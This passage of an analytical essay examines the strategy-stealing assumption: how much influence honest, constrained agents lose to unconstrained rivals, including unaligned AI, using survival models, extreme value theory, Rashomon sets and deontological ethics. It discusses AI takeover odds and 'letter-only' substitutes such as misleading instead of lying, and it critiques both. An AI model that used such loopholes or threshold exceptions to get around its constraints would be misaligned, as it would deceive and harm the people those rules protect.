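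The traders in his model have recursive preferences, which separate risk aversion (γ) from the willingness to delay consumption when returns are high. Economists call that willingness the intertemporal elasticity of substitution (IES). Standard models set the IES to 1/γ, so a trader who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven consumption over time.

Borovička considers a group that has lost nearly all its wealth. Prices then reflect the other group's beliefs, so the small group thinks some assets are bargains and expects high returns. With an IES above one, traders who expect higher returns save more. The small group may save enough for its wealth to grow faster than the large group's, even if its investments do badly. Borovička says the small group can "outsave" its extinction. The same mechanism may rescue the other group if it becomes small instead.

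Formulas from QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences*, a lecture that restates Borovička's results, give the size of these effects in an example. Suppose the economy's growth fluctuates by 2% a year, and one group overestimates growth by 0.4 percentage points. With a risk aversion of 5 and an IES of 2, the optimists' wealth grows about one point a year faster than the accurate group's when the optimists are nearly extinct. About 0.8 of that point comes from higher saving and the rest from holding more of the risky asset. When the accurate group is nearly extinct, its wealth grows 0.4 points a year faster than the optimists', because it bets against an asset that they have made too expensive. Neither group vanishes, because each one's wealth grows faster than the other's when it is nearly extinct.

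QuantEcon shows that both groups can survive only if risk aversion is greater than 1/IES. If it is lower, either group can take over, depending on luck. Traders with low risk aversion respond to losses by making more volatile investments, which makes further large losses more likely. If the two numbers are equal, as in standard models, the effects of risk premiums, volatility and saving combine so that only the accuracy of beliefs matters, and the more accurate group wins.

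Constrained agents can't count on the same effect, because Borovička's small group saves more in expectation of higher returns, and a trader who refuses to steal expects lower ones. In the same framework, if returns are certain, wealth grows at a rate of IES × (r − b), where r is the return and b is the trader's impatience. With an IES of 2, a return that is one point lower reduces growth by two points, because the trader also saves less. With an IES of one half, he saves more and growth falls by only half a point. Saving more in response to lower returns can shrink the growth gap but never close it, so he would have to become more patient than his rival to keep up.

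Borovička's result shows that a deficit measured while constrained agents are numerous may not apply once they are rare. If honest suppliers could charge more when few were left, their decline would stop at some positive share, but that share might be far too small to count as keeping a constant factor close to one.

### Spending on the present

Christiano's example in *The strategy-stealing assumption* also concerns patience. Humans in the example spend only a tenth of their resources on the long-run future, and so have odds of 9.9 to 1 against the AI. Christiano calls the AI's gain a one-time advantage because he considers only people's long-term preferences, and people who care less about the future count for less among these.

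This is correct if humans set aside a tenth of their resources once and then invest it as well as the AI invests its own. If they instead consume nine tenths of their income every year, their resources grow only a tenth as fast as the AI's. By the time the AI's resources have multiplied by 10^30, the humans' odds have fallen by a factor of 10^27.

The survival results suggest some reason to expect the milder outcome. Humans differ in patience, and it is enough for the owners of a tenth of human wealth to be as patient as the AI and earn the same returns. The impatient humans consume so much that their share of wealth shrinks toward zero, while the patient ones keep their odds of 9.9 to 1. The loss then happens only once, but the humans who still have influence at the end are the patient ones, whose values may differ from everyone else's.

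Wei Dai replied in the comments that Christiano's treatment was "too glib", because people might conclude on reflection that they should have given the long-term future much more weight. In that case, even a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Wei Dai also wasn't sure that the advantage would happen only once.

One can accept the arithmetic and still object that a constant factor can be a very large loss to someone who cares about the total. In Christiano's example, humans lose eight percentage points of all the resources there will ever be. If they set aside a thousandth instead of a tenth, they end up with only 9%. How bad this is depends on people's values. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible may regard it as a loss of nine tenths of everything, while someone who wants a good life for everyone on Earth may lose almost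 nothing.

Christiano answered that he does worry about people who don't understand or care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new ways to damage it. He was less concerned about people who opt out of the competition than about people who hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He thought this probably belonged on his list of ways the assumption can fail. Handing over resources weakens humans' position more than consuming them does. If humans with 99% of the resources consume half of what they own, their odds fall from 99:1 to 49.5:1. If they give that half to the AI, their odds fall to just under 1:1, because the AI's holdings grow by the same amount.

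Wei Dai also argued that human users make many kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist wouldn't, and that an AI that respects those mistakes will do much worse than one that corrects them, especially if unaligned AIs are there to exploit them. Mistakes that recur in every plan lower the growth rate, so they are more dangerous than a single decision to overspend. Christiano replied that he had in mind a user who asks the AI to acquire flexible influence and lets it work out how, rather than an AI that carries out the user's own business ideas. That would remove the user's planning errors, but not a considered refusal to let the AI lie or steal.

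## How the number and spread of strategies set the payoff gap

The single-contest bound and the growth formulas both assume the payoff gap is known. The simplest reason to expect a small gap is that there are usually many ways to reach the same end. If hundreds of different strategies have almost equal payoffs, a rule against some of them lowers the best available payoff only slightly, because one of the others will be nearly as good.

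### A model with random payoffs

Suppose there are N strategies whose payoffs are drawn independently from the same distribution. A rule permits a fraction p of them, regardless of their payoffs. The rival uses the best of all N strategies, while the constrained agent uses the best of the pN permitted ones. The calculations below apply standard extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. They don't come from the literature on strategy-stealing.

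If payoffs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the expected best payoff among n strategies is n/(n + 1). With N = 1,000 and p = 0.5, the constrained agent can expect 500/501 and the rival 1,000/1,001, a ratio of 0.999.

If payoffs are exponential, high ones are rarer. With an average payoff of 1, each extra unit divides the number of strategies that pay at least that much by about 2.7. The expected best of n strategies is then

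1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n

which comes to 6.79 for 500 strategies and 7.49 for 1,000. The ratio is 0.91.

Under a power law, the fraction of strategies that pay more than x falls in proportion to x^(−α), where α is called the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5, about a third as many strategies pay more than 200 as pay more than 100. The expected best of n strategies grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so N cancels out of the ratio:

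p^(1/α) = 0.5^(1/1.5) ≈ 0.63

Having more strategies therefore doesn't always help. With a million strategies instead of a thousand, the ratio rises to 0.95 for exponential payoffs but stays at 0.63 for the power law. The table shows how the ratio changes when a broader constraint permits fewer of the 1,000 strategies.

| Fraction permitted (p) | Uniform | Exponential | Power law, exponent 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
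| 50% | 0.999 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

These ratios average over cases where the best strategy is permitted and cases where it is forbidden. When half of the strategies are permitted, the best one is permitted half of the time, in which case the constrained agent loses nothing. When the best strategy is forbidden, the expected payoff gap between it and the best permitted one is 0.2% with uniform payoffs, 19% with exponential payoffs and 74% with the power law.

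The three distributions represent the three families of extreme value theory. Correa, Livanos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Posted Pricing and Competition in Large Markets* that if the maximum of a growing sample settles into a stable pattern after rescaling, that pattern must be one of three types. They give the uniform, exponential and Pareto (power-law) distributions as examples.

### Heavy tails

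A distribution has a heavy tail if very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore. When payoffs are distributed this way, a few strategies can be worth more than all the others together. With a power-law exponent of 1.1, for example, the best of 1,000 strategies has a higher expected payoff than the other 999 combined. If a rule forbids half of the strategies, the ratio of the constrained agent's expected best payoff to the unconstrained agent's falls to 0.53. As the exponent approaches 1, this ratio approaches p, the share of strategies permitted, because almost all of the expected payoff comes from the single best strategy, which is permitted with probability p.

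Economists have studied the distance between the best and second-best draws because it affects prices. *The Impact of Competition on Prices with Numerous Firms* (Gabaix, Laibson and colleagues, 2016) describes a market in which each of n firms gets a random level of quality and a customer buys from whichever firm offers the best value. The firm with the best product can charge a premium equal to its lead over the second best, so the premium measures how hard the best product is to replace.

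When quality is uniformly distributed, the premium shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so in a large market the best product has a near-perfect substitute. When quality is exponentially distributed, the premium stays the same however many firms there are. Under a power law, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α), so more competition makes the leader harder to replace. Even with a normal distribution, whose tail is thinner than the exponential's, Gabaix and colleagues find that going from 10 firms to 1,000 only about halves the premium.

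Their formulas also apply to strategies. With an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum payoff of 1, the average payoff is 3, but the best of 1,000 strategies has an expected payoff of 268 and the second best only 89. Giving up the best strategy therefore lowers an agent's expected payoff by two thirds, even if the second best is permitted.

Heavy tails occur in real data. Correa and colleagues estimated an exponent of 2.24 from the highest bids of 509 people in 97 eBay auctions of Cartier watches, treating the auctions as one. With that exponent, excluding a random half of the bidders would lower the expected highest valuation by about 27%.

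Their main theorem is about the loss from a different restriction, where a seller with one item must announce a single fixed price instead of using the best possible selling method. In a very large market, this doesn't reduce the expected value to the buyer if valuations belong to the same family as the uniform or exponential distribution. In the power-law family, it can reduce that value by up to about 29%.

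Nobody seems to have measured how the payoffs of strategies for gaining long-run influence are distributed. One reason to think the tail can't stay heavy forever is that no strategy can win more than the whole prize. Suppose payoffs follow the power law with exponent 1.5, but the whole prize is worth only 20. About eleven of the 1,000 strategies would then reach the maximum, and the chance that a random half of the strategies includes none of them would be well under 1%. The limit doesn't help if only one strategy comes close to winning everything.

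### When forbidden strategies pay more

The model assumes that whether a strategy is permitted is unrelated to its payoff. This is doubtful for lying, theft and violence. Societies forbid acts partly because those acts benefit the doer at other people's expense, and they have less need to forbid acts that benefit nobody. Forbidden strategies may therefore be over-represented among those with the highest payoffs.

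Suppose payoffs are exponentially distributed, and 500 permitted strategies pay 1 on average while 500 forbidden ones pay 2. The expected best permitted payoff is still 6.79, but the expected best forbidden payoff is 13.59, so the constrained agent gets about half as much. Adding more strategies of both kinds doesn't change this ratio. The best strategy overall is permitted in about 1 in 250 cases, compared with half in the original model.

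The payoff gap can be large even when payoffs have thin tails. If permitted payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1 and forbidden ones are uniform between 0 and 2, the best permitted strategy again has about half the payoff of the best forbidden one.

The effect is different if permitted and forbidden strategies can have equally high payoffs but fewer of the best ones are permitted. Suppose only 5 of the 100 strategies with the highest payoffs are permitted instead of 50. The best permitted payoff is then about 98% of the best overall with uniform payoffs, 61% with exponential payoffs and 14% with the power law. With uniform payoffs, even a rule that forbids most of the best strategies lowers the best available payoff only slightly, as long as a few permitted strategies come close to the maximum.

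There are also reasons to expect forbidden strategies to have lower payoffs. Some rules forbid acts that harm others without doing the perpetrator much good, such as vandalism. Others forbid acts that are tempting now but leave the perpetrator worse off later, as lying often does. People have also spent centuries openly improving permitted strategies such as trade, banking and insurance, while thieves have had to work in secret.

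However, these reasons mostly concern the typical forbidden act, but the payoff gap depends on the best one. Vandalism and petty theft may lower the average payoff of crime below that of honest work, but they don't make a successful coup less profitable.

The model also assumes that payoffs are independent, but similar strategies usually have similar payoffs. Suppose the 1,000 strategies are 10 basic plans with 100 slight variants each, and payoffs are exponential across plans. If the rule forbids five whole plans, the ratio depends on the 10 plans rather than the 1,000 strategies, and it falls from 0.91 to 0.78. If the rule instead forbids half of the variants of every plan, the best plan always has a permitted variant, so the gap is close to zero.

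A rule against forging documents might forbid only some variants of a business plan, since the firm can still sell the same product with genuine documents, whereas a rule against conquest forbids a whole plan.

### Rashomon sets

Machine learning research has made this reasoning exact for one kind of strategy, the predictive model. Accuracy takes the place of payoff, and the restriction is often that the model must be simple enough for a person to understand. In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film about conflicting accounts of the same crimes. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the lowest possible error.

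Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, asked how large this set must be to include a simple model. They first treated the simple models as a random sample of all models, much as the calculation above treats permitted strategies. Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 models are nearly as accurate as the best. A random sample of 5,156 is then enough to guarantee, with 99% probability, a model whose accuracy is close to the best, apart from errors due to limited data. If 5,000 of the models are nearly as accurate, a sample of 104 is enough.

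Semenova and colleagues call this example "artificial" because nobody chooses simple models at random. They suggest that it may still approximate how simple models are spread among complex ones. They also prove a theorem that, instead of randomness, assumes that a small change to a model causes only a small change in its error, and that every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model within some distance δ. If the set is large enough to contain several separate balls of radius δ, each ball contains at least one simple model that is also in the Rashomon set.

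The corresponding conditions for side constraints would be that small changes to a strategy have small effects on its payoff, and that every high-payoff forbidden strategy has a permitted one close to it. A firm that plans to forge a test certificate could instead wait a month for a real test. If the delay costs 2% of sales, the honest plan is a near-substitute. If a single buyer awards the whole contract next week, the honest plan's payoff drops to zero and the first condition fails, even though the two plans are almost identical.

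Other examples suggest that accurate simple models are common. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data. He also found that a version of his scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. When Rudin's own team tried to predict manhole fires in New York from very messy records, no complex method did better than logistic regression, a standard simple model.

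People may also give up on a restricted option too early. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) describes a competition whose organisers believed no model could be both accurate and interpretable for their data, although such models existed.

Rudin attributes the Rashomon effect to noise. When chance strongly affects the outcome, as in predicting who will repay a loan, no model can be very accurate and many come close to the limit. The effect may be weaker when the right answer is fixed, as in recognising a chair in a photograph, where very complex neural networks perform far better than other models. If strategies behave similarly, permissible substitutes should be common where luck limits what anyone can achieve and rarer where skill can decide the outcome, as in breaking a code.

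Accuracy is a favourable case for the near-substitute claim because it can't exceed 100%, which rules out a heavy tail. Simplicity also differs from honesty because nobody forbids complex models for being too accurate. A closer parallel is the search for less discriminatory models, which *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) lists as one use of Rashomon sets. The aim is to find a model that predicts reoffending about as well as the best one but discriminates less. A model may gain accuracy from the same information that makes it discriminatory, so the restriction and the payoff can be linked.

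A good permitted model can be hard to find even when one is known to exist. Semenova and colleagues note that finding the best model of a restricted kind can be much harder than running several standard methods. They therefore suggest running the standard methods first, since similar results from all of them suggest that the Rashomon set may be large. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for small decision trees that regularly recovers almost the whole Rashomon set with far less time and memory than earlier methods. A user can then look through the set for a model that meets requirements that are hard to write into a formula.

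A large Rashomon set may still contain little variety. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes between the number of near-best models, how much their predictions differ, and whether they rely on different information. If all the models depend on the same forbidden information, a constrained agent can't use any of them, however many there are.

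Near-best models can also stop being near-best when conditions change. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that if K of n data points change, a model that was within ε of the lowest error rate stays within ε + 2K/n of it. With 1,000 data points, a model within 1 percentage point of the best stays within 3 after ten points change. This bound is of little use once a large part of the data changes, and a rival who turns from trade to theft may change the contest that much.

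Uncertainty about which option is best reduces the advantage of having more options. In tests on medical images, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that among models that were statistically hard to tell apart, the ones that did best on one set of data often did worse on the next. If payoffs follow a bell curve and a rival can identify his best strategy with certainty, having 1,000 strategies instead of 500 raises his expected payoff by about 0.2 standard deviations. The gain falls to about 0.1 if his estimates have a correlation of only 0.5 with the true payoffs.

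## How the content of a constraint changes its price

In the random-payoff model, the fraction of all strategies that a rule permits depends on exactly what the rule forbids. "Do not lie" forbids a kind of act, while "do not cause false beliefs" forbids a result, however someone brings it about. Both rules protect people from deception, but they leave different substitutes available.

Suppose a builder is selling a house with a damp cellar. The house would be worth 100 if the cellar were dry. Treating the damp would cost a private buyer 40 but the builder only 10, so the house is worth 60 to a private buyer as it stands.

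| What the builder does | Builder receives | Buyer overpays by |
|---|---|---|
| Says the cellar is dry | 100 | 40 |
| Says truthfully that a survey found no damp, but not that the survey is ten years old | 95 | 35 |
| Says nothing about the cellar | 80 | 20 |
| Tells the buyer about the damp | 60 | 0 |
| Treats the damp before selling | 90 after costs | 0 |

A rule against lying costs the builder 5%, because the remark about the survey works nearly as well as the lie. A rule against causing false beliefs also forbids the remark, so his best option is to treat the damp, which costs him 10%. If he couldn't treat it more cheaply than the buyer, his best option would be to say nothing, which would cost him 20%. In that case, a broader rule that also required him to correct mistakes he hadn't caused would cost him 40%.

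### Acts and results

Broad rules against causing certain results can be impossible to follow. Suppose each person who hears a truthful advertisement has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misunderstanding it. An advertiser who reaches 5,000 people is more than 99% likely to give at least one of them a false belief, so a strict rule against causing any false beliefs would stop him from advertising.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) describes a similar problem with the view that our strictest duties cover every bad result our choices could have prevented. On that view, nobody could justify leaving one person to drown to save two others. Duties this broad often conflict, and when every option breaks a rule, there is no permissible strategy to compare with the forbidden one.

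But a rule against a result isn't always the stricter one. A lie that nobody believes breaks a rule against lying but not a rule against causing false beliefs. Joseph Heath (2007), in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business*, claims that almost all advertising is false by everyday standards, but he objects to advertising that works by exploiting buyers' ignorance, such as a "now fat free" label on a product that never contained fat, rather than to falsehood itself. Heath's rule would require a firm to remove the label but let it keep harmless exaggerations, whereas a rule against false statements would forbid the exaggerations and allow the label.

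### Substitutes that keep only the letter

In the first four rows of the table, anything the builder gains above 60 comes at the buyer's expense. The remark about the survey is a close substitute for the lie only because it deceives the buyer almost as well. This is a problem for the near-substitute claim, because if a forbidden strategy benefits its user through the wrong it does, a substitute that provides nearly the same benefit is likely to do nearly the same wrong.

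Treating the damp avoids the dilemma because it makes the house more valuable. One test for such substitutes is whether the strategy would still be profitable if it did the victim no harm. The lie would not be, since a buyer who knew the truth would pay only 60.

Some philosophers use a similar test to explain common judgements about killing. Most people think it is permissible to turn a runaway trolley from five workers towards one, but not to kill a healthy patient and give his organs to five others. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the five workers would be saved even if the one were not on the track, while the surgeon needs the patient's body to save the five.

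Many substitutes fail this test but break no rule as written. Heath calls their use "gaming". For example, some athletes without asthma take asthma drugs to improve their performance. Officials can't ban the drugs because other athletes need them. Traders at the energy company Enron exploited the rules of California's electricity market, and an internal review found no apparent problem with one of their strategies beyond a public-relations risk. Heath considers gaming unethical even when it is legal.

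Sandroni and Katz (2023) prove in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* that people can extensively manipulate any reasonable legal system openly, without misrepresentation or breaking any law. They also find that rules against evasion can have only limited success. Their results concern legal systems, but if personal rules are similar, an agent that follows only the letter of its constraints will usually have a close substitute for whatever they forbid. The near-substitute claim would then be true but not very reassuring, because the constraints would do little for the people they were meant to protect.

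An agent therefore can't combine the low cost of a narrow rule with the protection of a broad one. If the builder says honesty costs him only 5%, he means a kind of honesty that still lets him take 35 from the buyer.

Some people think that misleading someone is less bad than lying. In *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong*, Leo Katz writes that he finds it much easier to mislead than to lie, even when he faces no legal liability. No badly drafted law is involved in such cases, so he doubts that loopholes are just gaps between what a rule says and what its drafters wanted.

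The distinction matters to the speaker, as Katz's preference shows, but makes little difference to the buyer. A builder can consistently mention the survey if he refuses to lie because he wants to be someone who speaks the truth, but not if he refuses because buyers are entitled to make their own decisions.

### Foreseen harm and hired help

The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, distinguishes harm someone intends from harm they only foresee. On this view, nobody may intend to kill innocent people, even to prevent more killings, but good enough consequences might justify an act that will foreseeably kill some.

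Suppose a general can shorten a war by a month in either of two ways. He can bomb a residential district to terrify the population, or he can bomb an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill as many people who live nearby. The doctrine of double effect forbids the first plan but may allow the second. If it does, the payoff gap between the two plans is zero, and following the doctrine saves no lives.

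Unlike terror bombing, the factory plan would still work if the neighbours weren't there. The general could warn them, or attack at night if fewer people are nearby then, and lose little of the military benefit. Terror bombing has no such safer version. A plan whose harm is foreseen but not intended can therefore be adapted into a better substitute, provided the constraint also requires the agent to look for one.

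Without that requirement, the doctrine is easy to manipulate. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses what Katz calls "avoision", in which someone finds another purpose for an act he already wanted to do and reclassifies the harm as a side effect. A firm that sells below cost to bankrupt a competitor could say it only wants more customers. The encyclopedia adds that this assumes, controversially, that people can choose the reasons for which they act. Other critics think there is no real difference between intending a harm and being certain it will follow.

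Some philosophers base constraints on what an agent causes rather than what he intends. On their view, an agent who enables someone else to do wrong hasn't caused the wrong himself. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man may drive terrorists to a place where they can kill a policeman if that is the only way to save his family's lives, but he may not kill the policeman himself.

Hiring someone to carry out a forbidden act could be a very close substitute for doing it oneself. If a firm could steal a design worth 100, it might instead pay a hacker 5 to steal it, which leaves a gap of 5% between the two strategies. The competitor loses the same design either way. Unlike someone who drives a terrorist under duress, the firm wants the crime to happen. A rule against intending theft therefore forbids the arrangement, but a rule against causing theft may not, if paying the hacker counts only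 as enabling him.

A third position forbids only harm that an agent both intends and causes. Such a rule might allow the general to bomb the factory and the firm to hire the hacker. Adding conditions that an act must meet to be forbidden leaves more strategies available. This can only reduce what an agent gives up by obeying the rule, but it also gives victims less protection.

### Constraints that lapse

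A constraint can also require less sacrifice if it doesn't apply when the sacrifice would be too great. Piers Rawling's *Deontology* defines a threshold constraint as one that forbids a kind of act only up to a threshold. The view that constraints work this way is called threshold or moderate deontology. Tyler Cook, who defends it as a genuine form of deontology, says an agent may break a constraint to prevent consequences bad enough to cross the threshold. The threshold is usually very high for something as terrible as torturing an innocent person.

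Philosophers normally measure these consequences by the harm to everyone, not by the agent's losses in a competition. But suppose a group believes that the future will go much worse if it loses influence, and decides that it may steal whenever it would otherwise lose more than 5% of its resources. Then it can't lose more than 5% from any single decision not to steal.

The total loss has no such limit. If each decision costs a fraction τ of what the group still has, then after n decisions it is left with

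(1 − τ)^n

of its starting position. With τ = 0.05, it has less than half after 14 decisions and 0.6% after 100, although the rule never lapsed. If the losses apply to its odds, a majority that started with 99% of all resources ends up with about 37%.

This is the worst case, in which the group loses as much as the threshold allows on every decision. If the average loss is 0.1%, 100 decisions leave the group with about 90% of its starting position. A threshold is most useful against a single very large loss, such as a rival's first strike, and least useful against a long series of moderate ones.

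The group could instead limit its total loss. It could halve the threshold after each decision, from 5% to 2.5%, 1.25% and so on, and so keep at least 90% of its starting position however many decisions it faces. But by the eleventh decision it may steal whenever refusing would lose it more than 0.005% of its resources, so the constraint has almost disappeared. Alternatively, it could let the constraint lapse once the accumulated loss reaches 10%. The same theft might then be forbidden in January and permitted in December, only because the group had bad luck in between.

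The result also depends on what counts as one decision. A firm that decides customer by customer whether to pay bribes may never cross the threshold. If it chooses one policy for the next 100 customers, it could lose 99.4% of its business by refusing, and the constraint lapses immediately.

Cook names Larry Alexander and Anthony Ellis as critics of threshold deontology. A common objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. It is hard to see why theft should be wrong when refusing means losing 4.9% and permissible when refusing means losing 5.1%. A fixed threshold also gives an agent just below it a reason to increase what it would lose by being honest, perhaps by failing to prepare an honest alternative in time.

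### How much risk a defender must accept

The ethics of self-defence has a more developed account of imperfect substitutes. Defensive force must be necessary, which people usually take to mean that no less harmful option would stop the attack. In *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (2012), Seth Lazar argues that this definition fails because the options rarely have the same chance of success.

In his main example, a defender whose life is in danger can shoot his attacker dead, with a 0.9 chance of saving himself, or disarm her and break her rib, with a 0.5 chance. A rule that he must choose the least harmful option that could work gives no weight to his own interests, because it requires him to disarm her and would do so even if his chance were only 0.1.

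Another possible rule lets the defender choose the option with the best chance of success, provided that the harm is proportionate to the threat. But if disarming the attacker has a 0.85 chance of success, this rule lets the defender kill him to raise that chance to 0.9. Lazar finds such complete disregard for the attacker implausible. Counting options as equal if their chances are similar doesn't solve the problem, because it requires a cutoff for "similar", and the same objections apply on either side of it.

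Lazar therefore rejects fixed thresholds. The defender has to compare each option with every less harmful one and ask whether the extra harm it prevents justifies the extra harm it inflicts. The harms are morally weighted, so an unjustified attacker's interests count for less than the defender's, and a bystander's count for more than the attacker's. If one option inflicts 10 units of weighted harm and prevents 10, while another inflicts 15 and prevents 14, the second is unnecessary because it inflicts 5 more units to prevent 4 more.

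Lazar gives no numerical weights for real cases, but invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose the defender's life counts for 100, and the added harm of killing the attacker instead of breaking her rib counts for 20 after her interests are discounted. Shooting is then necessary only if it raises his chance of survival by at least 20 percentage points. He may shoot if disarming her gives him a 0.5 chance of survival, but not if it gives him a 0.85 chance. In the second case, he has to accept a risk of death 5 percentage points higher than if he shot. The required difference falls to 10 points if the attacker also threatens another person's life, and rises if a shot would endanger a bystander.

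Disarming falls short of shooting by a payoff gap of 44% in the first case and 6% in the second. A constraint of Nozick's kind fixes the forbidden acts in advance, and the gap follows from them. In Lazar's account, the size of the gap helps determine whether an act is forbidden. Killing is wrong when there is a good enough substitute, but it may be permissible when the substitute is poor.

This limits the defender's disadvantage in each confrontation, but small disadvantages can still accumulate. A defender who faces 20 such attacks and always disarms the attacker, with a 0.85 chance of surviving each time, has a 4% chance of surviving them all. If he always shot, he would have a 12% chance. Force must also be proportionate, so he may not put an attacker in hospital for a year to save himself from a broken wrist, even if nothing milder would work. An aggressor who keeps each attack small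 enough might therefore do a great deal of damage before serious force is justified.

Lazar judges necessity by the evidence available to the defender. If a hidden button would raise a barrier between him and his attacker, but he couldn't be expected to know about it, he may still shoot. Lazar thinks someone who knew exactly how could have avoided almost every real defensive killing. Better information therefore makes the constraint stricter, because more of the harmless options become available.

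Coordination has the same effect. In another of Lazar's examples, three people each face a separate attacker. Acting alone, each can survive only by killing, but together they could subdue all three attackers without killing anyone. Lazar argues that people who act as a group should be judged by what the group could do. A coalition of constrained agents may therefore have closer substitutes for forbidden strategies than any of its members has alone, but also fewer excuses for not using them.

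Some philosophers argue that armies may not attack civilians because such attacks are never necessary, which amounts to saying that a permissible strategy is always good enough to replace them. In a separate article, Lazar notes that people had often repeated this claim but never examined it in depth, and he tests it against research on attacks on civilians in wars between states, counterinsurgency and terrorism. If the protection of civilians depended only on this claim, they would lose it in any war where killing them worked much better than the alternatives.

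### When rivals break the rules

A constraint would be less of a disadvantage if it lapsed whenever a rival violated it. A firm that may lie to customers once its competitors do has no payoff gap against a liar. Heath considers this possibility for business, where he thinks competition does relax some ordinary moral rules. A petrol station owner who cuts his prices needn't ask how he would feel if the station across the road did the same, because price competition benefits everyone else. Similarly, runners who train harder make it harder for their rivals to win, but they also give the public a better race.

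Heath limits this exemption to strategies that serve the purpose of the competition. Firms may bargain hard and price aggressively, but they may not deceive customers, pass their costs on to the public or exploit loopholes. They also shouldn't lobby against laws that would correct such market failures. This standard permits more than everyday morality in some respects and less than the law in others. Heath admits that competitive pressure would probably prevent any corporation from meeting all these demands in the near term.

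A rival's misconduct doesn't change the rules. Heath compares a firm to an athlete whose opponent cheats, and says she should play fair even if she often loses. He allows that the pressure may excuse her cheating, but says it never justifies it. As Silver and Garofalo explain in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, someone with a justification has done nothing wrong, while someone with an excuse has done wrong but shouldn't be blamed. An excused strategy is therefore still forbidden, and an agent who plans to use it has given up the constraint.

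The main objection to relaxing a rule when a competitor breaks it is that the worst competitor would then set the rules for everyone. In 1994, Hungarian manufacturers were grinding old paint, much of it containing lead, into paprika to improve its colour. This pressured other firms to do the same, and the practice became so common that officials had to remove all paprika from the shops. If one firm's violation had made it permissible for others to adulterate their paprika too, the rule against poisoning customers would have stopped applying when customers needed it.

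A false suspicion could have the same effect. Suppose a firm has 99 honest competitors and a 1% chance of wrongly suspecting any given one of cheating. It then has a 63% chance of suspecting at least one, and so of concluding that it is allowed to cheat too.

Other philosophers think a rival's conduct can sometimes change what is permissible. Green (1991), in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?*, proposes five conditions under which widespread bad behaviour justifies joining in. Robert Hughes, in *Breaking the Law Under Competitive Pressure*, describes a market in which obeying a law costs more than any firm's profit margin. One firm breaks the law and cuts its prices. The others could sue, lobby for enforcement, organise a boycott or cut other costs, but if none of this works, they will probably go bankrupt.

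Hughes argues that firms must obey laws that directly define who may use which property or money, even if they fail as a result. He thinks fairness or self-preservation might justify breaking some other laws. His position would limit the losses from certain constraints without abandoning all of them, but the worst competitor could still weaken those other laws.

Silver and Garofalo suggest that a competitive disadvantage may excuse a firm because it threatens the firm's vital interests, though only if a firm is enough like a person to have them. They cite a former chairman of Allied Irish Bank, who told Ireland's parliament that if the bank had stopped lending before the 2008 crash, competitors would have taken its customers within a week, but that stopping would have damaged the bank less than the crash did. If he was right, stopping would have been the better strategy, and the pressure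 to match rivals came from looking only at the immediate loss.

The ethics of self-defence offers a way to take a rival's violations into account without letting the rival set the rules. In Lazar's account, an unjustified attack reduces the weight of the attacker's interests, but not of anyone else's. By analogy, an honest paprika maker may treat dishonest competitors more harshly, for example by exposing them or taking them to court, but he may not put lead in his customers' food.

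## Buying and growing instead of taking

A firm that wants a competitor's design can often buy a licence instead of stealing the files. The same approach works for land, machines and anything else an owner might agree to sell, so buying is the most general substitute for taking.

### What consent costs

Suppose a resource is worth G to the agent who wants it, and giving it up costs the owner L. If stealing is free, a thief gains G. A buyer has to pay at least L, or the owner will refuse, so he gains at most G − L. Usually he pays more, because the owner wants part of the surplus too. If the owner captures a fraction β of it, the buyer gains

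(1 − β)(G − L)

and the payoff gap between buying and stealing is

ε = β + (1 − β) × L/G

The table shows the buyer's gain when G is 100.

| Owner's loss (L) | Buyer's gain at best | Payoff gap | Buyer's gain with an even split | Payoff gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% | 45 | 55% |
| 50 | 50 | 50% | 25 | 75% |
| 95 | 5 | 95% | 2.5 | 97.5% |

A forbidden strategy can have a permissible near-substitute if it creates value, but not if it only transfers value. Taking a machine from someone who hardly uses it creates value if the thief can do much more with it, and someone who buys the machine instead can capture most of that value. Taking cash creates no value, and buying can't replace it because nobody sells a hundred-dollar bill for ten dollars.

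Even when a theft would create value, buying is a close substitute only if the buyer keeps most of the surplus. If ten people own idle machines, competition between them pushes the price down towards 10. If a second buyer would pay 80 for the only machine, the price is at least 80. Theft also carries expenses and risks, such as weapons and prison, which reduce or eliminate its advantage over buying.

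The seller's gain also matters when the seller is a rival. Suppose two sides have 500 each, and one owns a machine worth 10 to it and 100 to the other. Theft would leave the thief with 600 and the victim with 490, which gives the thief odds of 1.22 to 1. If the other side buys the machine for 55, both end up with 545 and the odds stay even. The seller's gain matters much less if the buyer has 500 and everyone else has 50,000 in total. Theft would then raise the buyer's odds by about 20%, and a purchase at the same price would raise them by about 9%.

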